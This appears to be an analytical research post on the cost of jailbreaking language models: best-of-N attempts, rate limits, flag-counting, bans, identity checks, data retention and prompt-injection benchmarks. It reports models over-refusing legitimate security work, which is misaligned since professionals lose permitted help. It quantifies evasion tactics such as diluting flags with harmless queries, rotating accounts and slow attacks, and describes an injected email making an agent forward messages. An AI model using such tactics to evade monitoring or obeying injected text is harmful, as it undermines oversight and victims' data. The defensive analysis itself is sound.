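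| 10,000 attempts, full-length answers | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 minute | 13 minutes | Seconds |
| 1,000,000 attempts, short refusals | 12 calendar months | 10 minutes | 2 hours | About a minute |
| 1,000,000 attempts, full-length answers | 88 calendar months | 1 hour 40 minutes | 21 hours | 13 minutes |

Only two of these figures would trouble a patient attacker, and both come from the spending cap. An attacker with a Start account could make a million short attempts in 17 hours if the per-minute limits were the only ones, but $500 a month pays for about 83,000, so a million would take 12 months. If a classifier blocks nearly all of the cybersecurity attempts and Anthropic doesn't charge for them, a million would again take 17 hours, since blocked queries still count towards the per-minute limits. The cap also allows more attempts whenever prices fall. At Fable 5.1's prices, $500 would buy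 about 67,000 short refusals.

Other rules slow an attacker slightly. New organisations may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. A "ramp limit" stops an account's usage from jumping suddenly, although the limit rises as successful usage grows. Batches are exempt from the ramp limit but have a separate limit on how many queries can wait at once. For a Start account this is 200,000, with up to 100,000 in each batch, so ten thousand attempts fit in one batch. Cached text doesn't count towards the input limit, so caching a long reusable text saves time as well as money.

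None of this changes p. If an account can make r attempts a day, k accounts can make r × t × k attempts in t days. If the provider halves r, the attacker needs twice as many days or twice as many accounts to make the same number of attempts. The attacker's costs then also include replacing any accounts the provider closes, which depends on monitoring.

Modest cuts in the number of attempts help only a little because of the shape of the curve. With an exponent of 0.4, the provider has to reduce attempts by a factor of almost six to double the share of requests that withstand every attempt.

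Rate limits strict enough to seriously slow an attacker would also stop ordinary business. To make a million attempts take a year on one account, a provider would have to allow only about two queries a minute, or fewer than 3,000 a day. Anthropic's Scale tier allows 13,000 a minute. A company with 1,000 employees who each send ten queries a day needs 10,000 queries in a working day. Automated work can need far more. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model working on parts of one job, and such a job can send queries as fast as an attack does.

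### Limits that tighten after a flag

Honest customers and attackers may send the same number of queries, but a classifier should flag far more of the attackers' queries. A provider can therefore leave the general rate limits high and restrict only accounts that have many flagged queries.

Suppose a provider pauses an account for the rest of the day after 20 flags, and its classifier flags 90% of an attacker's attempts. The attacker gets about 22 attempts a day, so ten thousand attempts take 450 days on one account instead of ten minutes. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of an honest customer's queries, that customer can send about 40,000 a day before reaching the same limit.

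A stricter version makes the account wait after each flag, doubling the wait every time. If the first wait is one second, the account gets about 25 flagged attempts in the first year, however fast the attacker's script is. This is close to a cap on attempts, like a bank locking an account after several wrong passwords.

Both versions work poorly for very large customers. A business that sends a million queries a day would collect about 500 false flags, so a limit of 20 would cut it off early in the day. Setting the limit as a share of queries avoids this, but then an attacker can dilute the flags with harmless queries. Vetted customers could have a larger allowance, but this requires a vetting process.

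A limit based on flags also depends on the classifier detecting the attempts. If the model refuses an attempt that the classifier didn't flag, that attempt doesn't count against the attacker's allowance unless the provider counts refusals too. An attacker with 100 accounts would also need only four and a half days instead of 450. Still, this is the only kind of rate limit considered here that restricts attackers much more than other users.

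### What is the success worth?

An attack that costs sixty dollars is expensive if it only produces an embarrassing screenshot, but very cheap if it gives the attacker access to a bank's systems. A successful attack is also worth more if the attacker can reuse it.

If finding a reusable prompt costs S, and the prompt then works with probability q on each attempt, R answers cost about

S/R + c/q

each. As R grows, the first term shrinks, and the attacker ends up paying little more than an ordinary customer. Anthropic's bug bounty gives a rough idea of S. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic offered up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, with biological weapons questions as the target. Spread over twenty answers, $45,000 is $2,250 each. Spread over 10,000 answers by a group that shares the prompt, it is $4.50 each.

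Simple repetition can be cheaper than that for a small project. At 0.6 cents per attempt, getting twenty answers costs less than $45,000 if p is above about 0.0003%, not counting the labour of checking. A bounty is only a loose guide to what criminals would pay, because the participants had free access to the model and no fear of arrest.

The more buyers a jailbreak prompt has, the sooner it is likely to reach the provider and stop working. The same report describes contractors who search criminal forums and markets for universal jailbreaks, and lists public availability among the factors that determine how Anthropic responds.

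Without a reusable prompt, a task that needs m separate successes takes about m/p attempts if each attempt at any part succeeds with probability p. If the parts differ in difficulty, the total is the sum of 1/p for each part, so one very hard part can account for most of the attempts. If a task needs nineteen answers at p = 1% and a twentieth at p = 0.001%, the nineteen take 1,900 attempts on average and the twentieth takes 100,000. A defence that permanently blocks one essential step stops the whole project, even if the other nineteen remain easy.

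The calculation also depends on the attacker being able to retry each part separately. Some tasks need several harmful answers in a row within one conversation, and a refusal may force the attacker to start again. At a 10% success rate per step, getting six answers separately takes 60 attempts on average, but getting six in a row takes a million conversations if every refusal forces a restart.

Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning about biological weapons in its risk report. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work across many questions without making the answers worse. Accuracy matters more as the number of answers grows. If a jailbreak leaves each answer with an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that twenty answers are all correct is about 1%. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might instead get a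 detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and it is less confident in its safeguards in that case. Repeated attempts are also much more dangerous then, because one success is enough.

### How the severity scale counts effort

Anthropic's 2026 draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks is meant to combine effort and reuse into a single rating. Anthropic scores each technique on four axes and adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

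| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets much further than with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the scoring stops and it gets level 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique had found a critical flaw in widely used software, which fits the case where an attacker needs only one lucky result.

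The scale accounts for the effort of repeated attempts on several axes. Discoverability covers the effort of finding a technique, and one that takes months of specialist work to find can score zero. Ease of weaponization covers the effort of using the technique, including retries. Having to sort good answers from bad ones lowers the capability gain, because the attacker has to supply expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

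That last rule fits the arithmetic well. But the scale still counts many retries as a burden, even though a script can make 10,000 for $60. The scale would be more informative if it also recorded the expected spend per success, the hours of skilled labour and the time the attack takes under the provider's current limits. These figures would need updating whenever prices or limits changed, but the scale already allows such revisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell software flaw is serious in December 2021 but scores zero today, because every scanner now detects it.

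### Does delay help the defender?

The view that costs deter only casual attackers is mostly right on price alone. FAR.AI broke two current models for less than $300 each, and a small criminal group could afford even the $6,000 needed for an attack that succeeds once in a million attempts. Anthropic argues that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks very costly, but that cost comes mainly from the low chance that any one attempt succeeds and the skilled labour of finding a jailbreak that works, and API prices add little to it.

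Defenders of rate limits reply that a delay gives the provider time to notice the attack and patch the weakness. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly the provider responds. If the provider takes an hour, a Start account can make 60,000 short attempts first, enough to break most requests with p above about 0.002%. The limit of 20 flags a day would allow about one attempt in that hour, if the attacker spaced them steadily. At p = 0.1%, a full day of attempts under that limit gives the attacker only about a 2% chance of success.

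Anthropic's published rate limits delay attackers too briefly to be much use on their own. Limits that tighten after a flag could delay them long enough, provided that somebody acts on the flags. Acting on flags was not a priority for Anthropic's biological safeguards in February 2026, when the company said in its risk report that it had cut back on reviewing traffic after the fact because the results were not actionable enough. By Fable 5.2, Anthropic was keeping customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

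Attackers can also use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download. They can run it without an account, a rate limit or a provider's classifier, and can retrain it to stop refusing. They pay only for computing. So an attacker has no reason to spend more on breaking a commercial model than its extra ability over an open-weight model is worth.

Sometimes a model gives attackers no ability they couldn't get elsewhere. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, it found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Making those answers more expensive on Fable 5 would not have protected anyone. Anthropic therefore tries to block Fable 5 only from finding vulnerabilities that other widely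 available models can't find. A higher cost per success can still make a difference for those vulnerabilities.

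## What can monitoring whole accounts achieve that checking each attempt cannot?

A classifier that judges each attempt separately applies the same check to the ten-thousandth attempt as to the first, even after blocking the previous 9,999. Account-level monitoring adds up any flags that failed attempts leave, so the thousands of attempts that make a success likely also make the provider likely to notice the attacker and close the account.

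### How flags add up

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an attacker's attempts and wrongly flags 0.05% of an honest customer's queries. The second figure is the rate at which Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged traffic on Sonnet 4.5. This classifier would be nearly useless for blocking individual attempts, since 19 out of 20 would get past it. But if the provider acted on every account with at least three flags in 100 queries, it would catch about 88% of attackers and only about 2 in 100,000 honest customers.

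Both figures come from the binomial formula. If the classifier flags each query independently with probability r, the chance of exactly k flags in n queries is

[n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × r^k × (1 − r)^(n−k)

The chance of three or more flags is 1 minus the sum of this formula for k = 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the same calculation for longer histories, with a higher flag threshold so that very few honest accounts reach it.

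| Queries on the account | Flags required | Honest accounts that reach it | Attackers caught, 5% flagged | Attackers caught, 1% flagged | Attackers caught, 0.2% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 in 100,000 | 26% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 3 | 2 in 100,000 | 88% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 17 | 2 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 78% |

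An attacker who usually evades the classifier can last longer, but probably not for 10,000 attempts, even if the classifier flags only one in 500.

If a monitor flags 5% of an attacker's queries and 0.05% of an honest customer's, each flag multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 100. Each query without a flag multiplies those odds by about 0.95, so 20 queries without a flag cut an honest customer's odds by nearly two-thirds. An attacker triggers one flag every 20 attempts on average, so the odds grow about 38-fold with every 20 attempts. For an attacker, these odds therefore grow exponentially with the number of attempts, while the chance of breaking a given request grows at most proportionally.

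A best-of-N attack also leaves evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the attacker gets about 10,000 refusals per success, mostly for slight variations of the same request. Few honest customers do anything similar. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes repeated attempts to get around refusals among the misuse that operators should monitor.

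UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated attack that beat two leading companies' classifiers. But the attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which were flagged, and it ran on accounts that were exempt from bans.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being flagged. But an attacker who finds a wording that a deterministic classifier doesn't flag can resend it without adding to the flag count. The provider would then have to rely on the refusals.

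### False flags cluster

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate rule catches many honest customers. If ten accounts in a million belong to attackers, the three-flag rule catches about nine of them and about 20 honest customers. A human reviewer could easily check 29 accounts.

The figure of 20 assumes that every honest customer has the same flag rate, but people who work in security or biology ask far more questions that resemble an attacker's. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to such professionals, and the classifier flags 4% of their queries and 0.01% of everyone else's. The average flag rate is still 0.05%, but about 77% of the professionals would reach three flags in 100 queries. In a million accounts, that is about 7,700 professionals, compared with nine attackers.

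A longer history doesn't help the provider tell a security tester from a criminal if a classifier flags their queries at similar rates, such as 4% for the tester and 5% for the criminal. The provider has to read the exchanges or find out who the customer is.

Professionals have also complained about individual blocks. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked in April 2026 after asking Anthropic's coding tool to look for interesting patterns in new software settings. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that refusals take up time that security teams can't spare during an attack. When Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, investigated a breach of its systems in July 2026, its usual commercial model refused to help, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model, which delayed its response.

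Anthropic has responded by vetting professionals and relaxing some of the checks for them. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company blocks work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and does not lift those blocks through its ordinary application process. For dual-use work, which can serve attack or defence, people can apply to the Cyber Verification Program through the *Cyber Use Case* form. Independent researchers can apply too, but Anthropic currently offers them only the access tier meant for defensive work.

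Safeguards can still wrongly flag users who have been vetted. In a September 2026 email to program members, Anthropic (2026) explained how to report a block on work that their approval covers, and said it would use the reports to refine its safeguards.

Vetting also helps with monitoring, because a provider can compare a security tester with other security testers instead of with the average customer. But a criminal who passes the vetting becomes much harder to spot by counting flags.

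### What a ban costs the attacker

The effect of a ban depends on how easily the attacker can replace the account. If a request succeeds on 0.01% of attempts and each attempt costs one cent, a success takes 10,000 attempts on average, or $100 of queries. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker loses about 500 accounts along the way, which adds $2,500 at $5 per account.

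In general, if each attempt costs c, leads to a ban with probability d and succeeds with probability p, and a new account costs a, the average cost of a success is

(c + d × a) / p

| Price of a new account | Queries | Accounts | Total per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $100 | $250 | $350 |
| $5 | $100 | $2,500 | $2,600 |
| $100 | $100 | $50,000 | $50,100 |

If accounts cost $5 each, bans make every attempt 26 times as expensive. Because this factor is the same for easy and hard requests, bans on replaceable accounts raise the offset without changing the exponent, just as a filter that misses one attack in 26 would.

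The result is very different if the attacker can't come back. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

p / (p + d − p × d)

| Per-attempt success rate (p) | Average attempts needed without bans | Chance of success before a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.2% |

For hard requests, the chance is close to p divided by d, and a larger budget doesn't improve it. In the earlier worked example, with a Beta distribution and an exponent of 0.4, one person would break about 44% of the requests before a ban, compared with 98% after 100,000 attempts without bans. A ban tied to a person therefore limits how much that person can break, even though no request is unbreakable. The limit applies to each person separately, so if 500 people each tried the hardest request in the table, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one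 of them succeeded.

Attackers can get easy successes before the provider has enough evidence to ban them. An attacker who will accept any success, and tries a different request from the worked example each time, has about a two-thirds chance of getting one before the ban.

Bans can also interrupt someone who already has a working jailbreak. If a prompt works half the time and each attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker gets ten answers on average and has only about a 14% chance of getting the twenty that a longer project might need. However, a good jailbreak may also avoid the flags, and the attacker may then never be banned.

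All of these figures assume that the ban takes effect immediately. If reviewing a flag takes an hour, a Start account can make 60,000 short attempts in that time, and at least one would almost certainly succeed even if each had only a 0.01% chance. A provider can avoid this by automatically pausing the account until the review is done, but honest customers who are flagged then lose access while they wait.

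### Detectors that read an account's history

Counting flags doesn't work if none of the attacker's queries looks harmful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who split a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions, put them to a strong model, and have a weaker, unguarded model combine the answers.

The researchers tested this on 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models usually get wrong. When they asked GPT-5 directly, it correctly answered about 1% of the questions. The best of four jailbreak methods raised that share to 19%, and splitting the questions raised it to 51%.

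They then tested how well a detector could recognise the queries, measured by AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. LlamaGuard 3, after extra training on examples of each attack, reached 0.89 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.76 on the split questions.

Brown and colleagues first gave a detector each user's most recent queries, up to about 100. An attacker can evade this detector by sending enough harmless queries to push the suspicious ones out of that set. The researchers' improved version, a stateful detector, scores every query a user has sent and keeps the 30 most suspicious. A classifier then uses those 30 together to predict whether the user is an attacker.

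| Classifier | AUC, single queries | AUC, stored history |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 8B, with extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more, perhaps because it is better at connecting separate pieces of a task. Even so, an AUC of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans. If attackers' scores and honest users' scores each followed a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest users would catch only about 21% of attackers.

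The test is harder than ordinary monitoring in two ways. The researchers built the honest users' histories from biosecurity questions that models normally answer, so these users resemble biology specialists more than typical customers. Split tasks are also harder to detect than jailbreak prompts. A stateful detector should do better against a best-of-N attacker, who sends the harmful request openly thousands of times, though the study didn't test that. The simulated users had between 10 and 400 queries each, so the AUC figures don't show how quickly detection improves as a history grows.

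Attackers can still hide among harmless queries. Brown and colleagues found that mixing in enough of them sharply raised the false alarm rate of every classifier they tried. Counting flags has the same weakness. If an attacker sends 99 harmless queries with each of 100 attempts, the account has 10,000 queries and about ten flags, while an honest account of that size would have about five. The 17-flag rule in the first table would detect this attacker about 3% of the time, compared with 88% if the attacker sent the same 100 attempts alone. But the attacker has to pay for 100 times as many queries.

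The defence also assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate between accounts, but respond that new accounts cost money and may need new payment details, and that rotation can itself create suspicious patterns. They add that providers may want stronger identity or payment checks.

### One attacker with thousands of accounts

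Monitoring depends on connecting an attacker's accounts as well as counting flags. Suppose an attacker splits 1,000 attempts equally among 100 accounts, and the classifier flags 5% of the attempts. Only about one account will reach three flags. If the provider can tell that the accounts belong together, it will see about 50 flags in 1,000 queries, whereas honest traffic would average one flag in 2,000.

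Large networks of fake accounts already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that the company attributes to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Much of the access came through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with other customers' traffic to make them harder to detect. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

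The 500 accounts in the ban calculation would be a small part of such a network. The network's accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, far more than the 20 attempts assumed in that calculation. This comparison overstates how long an attacker's accounts would last, because most distillation queries look harmless and raise fewer flags than openly dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the campaigns continued between May and July, when operators linked to Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

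One developer also searched for weaknesses by sending over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the developer used those methods in a larger campaign.

Bans haven't kept out people seeking help with dangerous biology either. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude, after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic's origin. The operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

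These cases support the view that bans on replaceable accounts only add to an attacker's costs. By looking beyond single exchanges, Anthropic connected the accounts in the distillation campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It now tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation and act against the whole operation, instead of banning one account at a time.

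Context also helped with research that a classifier can't judge from the text alone. In two cases involving toxins, the biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to medicines. The customers' affiliations and attempts to hide their work gave investigators more evidence. But context also produces false leads. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

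An account may also serve many people. Anthropic investigated one that a reseller used to relay tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a matter of days. One customer's flagged messages would count against all the others, whose harmless queries would make the flagged messages a smaller share of the account's traffic.

### Banning a person instead of an account

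An identity check can make a ban harder to escape. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, carries out the check. Anthropic can require the check when an account shows signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail.

An identity check that comes only after suspicious activity doesn't produce the 0.2% chance in the earlier table, because an attacker with a fake account can abandon it when the check appears and start again with another. This is no worse for the attacker than losing the account to a ban. To tie a ban to a person, the provider has to verify that person's identity before the first attempt and recognise them if they return with a different document. Even then, an attacker may be able to buy or borrow someone else's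 identity.

Checking everyone in advance would burden millions of harmless users, so a provider may prefer to require checks only for the riskiest abilities. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that programs for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

The checks have caused privacy complaints. Under a policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic can collect ID scans, selfies and facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face. Some US state laws may treat these templates as biometric information, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). Users had also criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The privacy complaint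 is hard to resolve because a provider needs to keep some identifying information to recognise a banned person.

Anthropic's spokesperson told reporters that the policy applies to a small group of users, whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and lets them appeal instead of being suspended outright. Anthropic also says that Persona stores the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic looks at them only when needed, such as to review an appeal, and doesn't train models on them.

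Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee access. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said they lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. According to its help page, the company may ban an account after verification if the user created it in an unsupported location, and users can appeal.

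### Monitoring needs a record

A provider can review an account's history only if it stores that history. Many businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. These businesses may handle medical records, legal advice or secret source code, which could leak if the provider kept copies.

The three-flag rule needs only a count of flags, which a provider could still keep without storing any text. But without the text, a reviewer couldn't read the exchanges to tell a security tester from a criminal, a stateful detector would have no queries to compare, and the provider couldn't check old traffic after learning about a new attack.

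Attackers have used this gap. The platform behind the chikungunya request sent its users' queries through a service with zero data retention to hide what the queries contained. After the bans in May, those users kept reaching Claude through partners that also offered zero data retention.

Anthropic tightened its rules the following month. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, including for organisations that had zero data retention. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data for safety purposes.

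Some businesses would not accept this, and Anthropic changed course in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that monitors for misuse while storing the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The company said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers. It said it still needed a record because some attackers use stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic temporarily gave up part of the record it had said it needed.

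By late November, businesses could keep the data on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). This addresses the worry about Anthropic holding the data, but a copy is still mandatory, an objection Popular AI (2026) had raised in August in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*. Separate storage may also make it harder for a provider to notice the same attacker using several customers' accounts.

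The Cyber Verification Program has had to make a similar compromise. In April 2026, its application form excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic now requires members to allow data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, except organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models. These organisations may have passed stricter checks, but the exception still limits Anthropic's monitoring of people it allows to do riskier work.

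A 30-day record can also miss a slow attack. If 5% of attempts are flagged, an account that makes one attempt a day averages 1.5 flags in any 30-day period and will usually stay below three. Going this slowly hardly helps an attacker with a single account, who would need 27 years to make 10,000 attempts, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need ten days.

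## What if the attacker has no account to lose?

A ban only hurts an attacker who needs the account. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an AI agent working for somebody else reads them. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked.

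The attacker now gets one attempt each time an agent reads the hostile text. Each attempt falls within the rate limit of the agent's user, who also pays for it. Suppose 10,000 agents, each on a different account, read a page whose hidden text works 0.1% of the time. The attacker gets ten victims on average, although no account has made more than one attempt. Counting flags per account would show nothing unusual, and banning a flagged account would punish a victim.

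The attacker usually gets less feedback than someone who attacks a model directly. A jailbreaker reads every refusal. Someone who plants text on a web page may learn only about successes, when the stolen data arrives. A failure could mean that the agent ignored the text, that a filter caught it, or that no agent visited the page. Anthropic adds, in its system card for Claude Opus 5, that real attackers typically don't know how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model.)

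But an attacker can practise elsewhere. Gray Swan, a security company, makes an automated attacker called Shade that learns from its failures. For the Opus 5 tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it on Opus 5. Only 0.56% of its attempts succeeded, but it broke 13 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each. Shade had practised on the same scenarios, and a real attacker could get part of that advantage by practising on a copy of the victim's agent. The provider could then ban or limit the attacker only during practice.

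### Measuring success within k attempts

These tests use scenarios instead of requests. Each one has an agent, an ordinary task and a harmful action that the attacker wants. Evaluators report the chance of at least one success within k attempts, averaged over the scenarios. This average is the same quantity as ASR@N.

They don't need a separate experiment for each k. If n attempts at a scenario included c successes, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

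1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four successes in 200 attempts give 2% for one attempt, 19% for ten and 94% for a hundred.

Some published figures are averages over all attempts, though they can look like the rate of success within k attempts. In Anthropic's browser test, an attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and new safeguards cut the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% of the attacks the model encountered. If every environment had a 1.4% chance of being broken on each attempt, 100 attempts would break about 76% of them. If the successes all came from a few very weak environments, the share of environments broken could be close to 1.4%.

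### What the Opus 4.5 figures imply

Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a chart of results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Willison (2025) transcribed the numbers in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The last two columns, calculated from his transcription, show how fast the failure share fell.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Local exponent, 1 to 10 | Local exponent, 10 to 100 |
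|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, ten attempts would break 38% of the scenarios and a hundred would break 99%. The measured figure for a hundred attempts is far lower, at 63%, so the scenarios must differ in difficulty.

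The failure share on Opus 4.5 fell from 95.3% to 66.4% and then to 37.0%, which gives exponents of 0.16 and 0.25. The rise in the exponent isn't good evidence of an upward drift, because a failure-share curve is always flatter at the start. The slope of −log(ASR@N) falls from 0.45 to 0.37.

Three points are also too few to determine the rest of the curve. If the slope of 0.25 continued, 1,000 attempts would break about 79% of scenarios and 10,000 would break about 89%. But suppose that 37% of the scenarios were unbreakable and each of the others had a 7.5% chance of breaking per attempt. The success rates at the three measured points would then be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly the published figures, and the attack would never break more than 63% of scenarios. A measurement at 1,000 attempts would help distinguish these cases.

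The 63% probably overstates the danger from hidden text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported it as the success rate for prompt injection, which it described as slipping in hidden instructions. But Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has two charts from this benchmark. One covers only indirect attacks, and the other adds jailbreaks and direct injections, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 later gave Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% at 100 attempts on the indirect attacks. That run didn't use extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, and Gray Swan had corrected some of the grading. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the 63% comes from the combined chart, and that in many of the successful attacks the attacker needed an account.

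### Which developers publish a curve

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card reports Shade's results after one attempt and after 200. In the computer-use tests, the model operates a computer through the buttons and menus on its screen.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, either thinking mode | Off or on | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, extended thinking | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
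| Computer use, extended thinking | On | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Computer use, standard thinking | Off | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Computer use, standard thinking | On | 10.0% | 64.3% |

In later cards, Anthropic gives 14 as the number of scenarios in this test, and the 200-attempt figures match whole numbers out of 14. If that number applies here, the safeguards would have reduced the broken scenarios from 11 to 8 with extended thinking. The test was harsh because Gray Swan had optimised the attacker against Claude and the agent could always find the hidden text.

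By the time of the Opus 5 card in July 2026, Anthropic had moved to a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the submitted attacks and kept those that worked on many models. For the Fable 5.1 card in September, it enlarged the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804.

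| Model | Scenarios | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 0.5% | Not given | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 0.2% | Not given | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 3.1% | Not given | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

On the original benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen against Opus 5. On the enlarged benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. These results predate the GPT-6 series, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2.

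Anthropic chose which results to publish, but the comparison doesn't obviously favour its models. Gray Swan tested Claude without its special protections against injection, and tested competitors through their public services, which may include such protections. Attacks tailored to a model work better on it, so in September Anthropic dropped results for models that people had attacked in the competitions.

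In early 2026, VentureBeat identified Anthropic as the only developer publishing numbers of this kind. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many tests without giving their results. OpenAI gives averages for indirect attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

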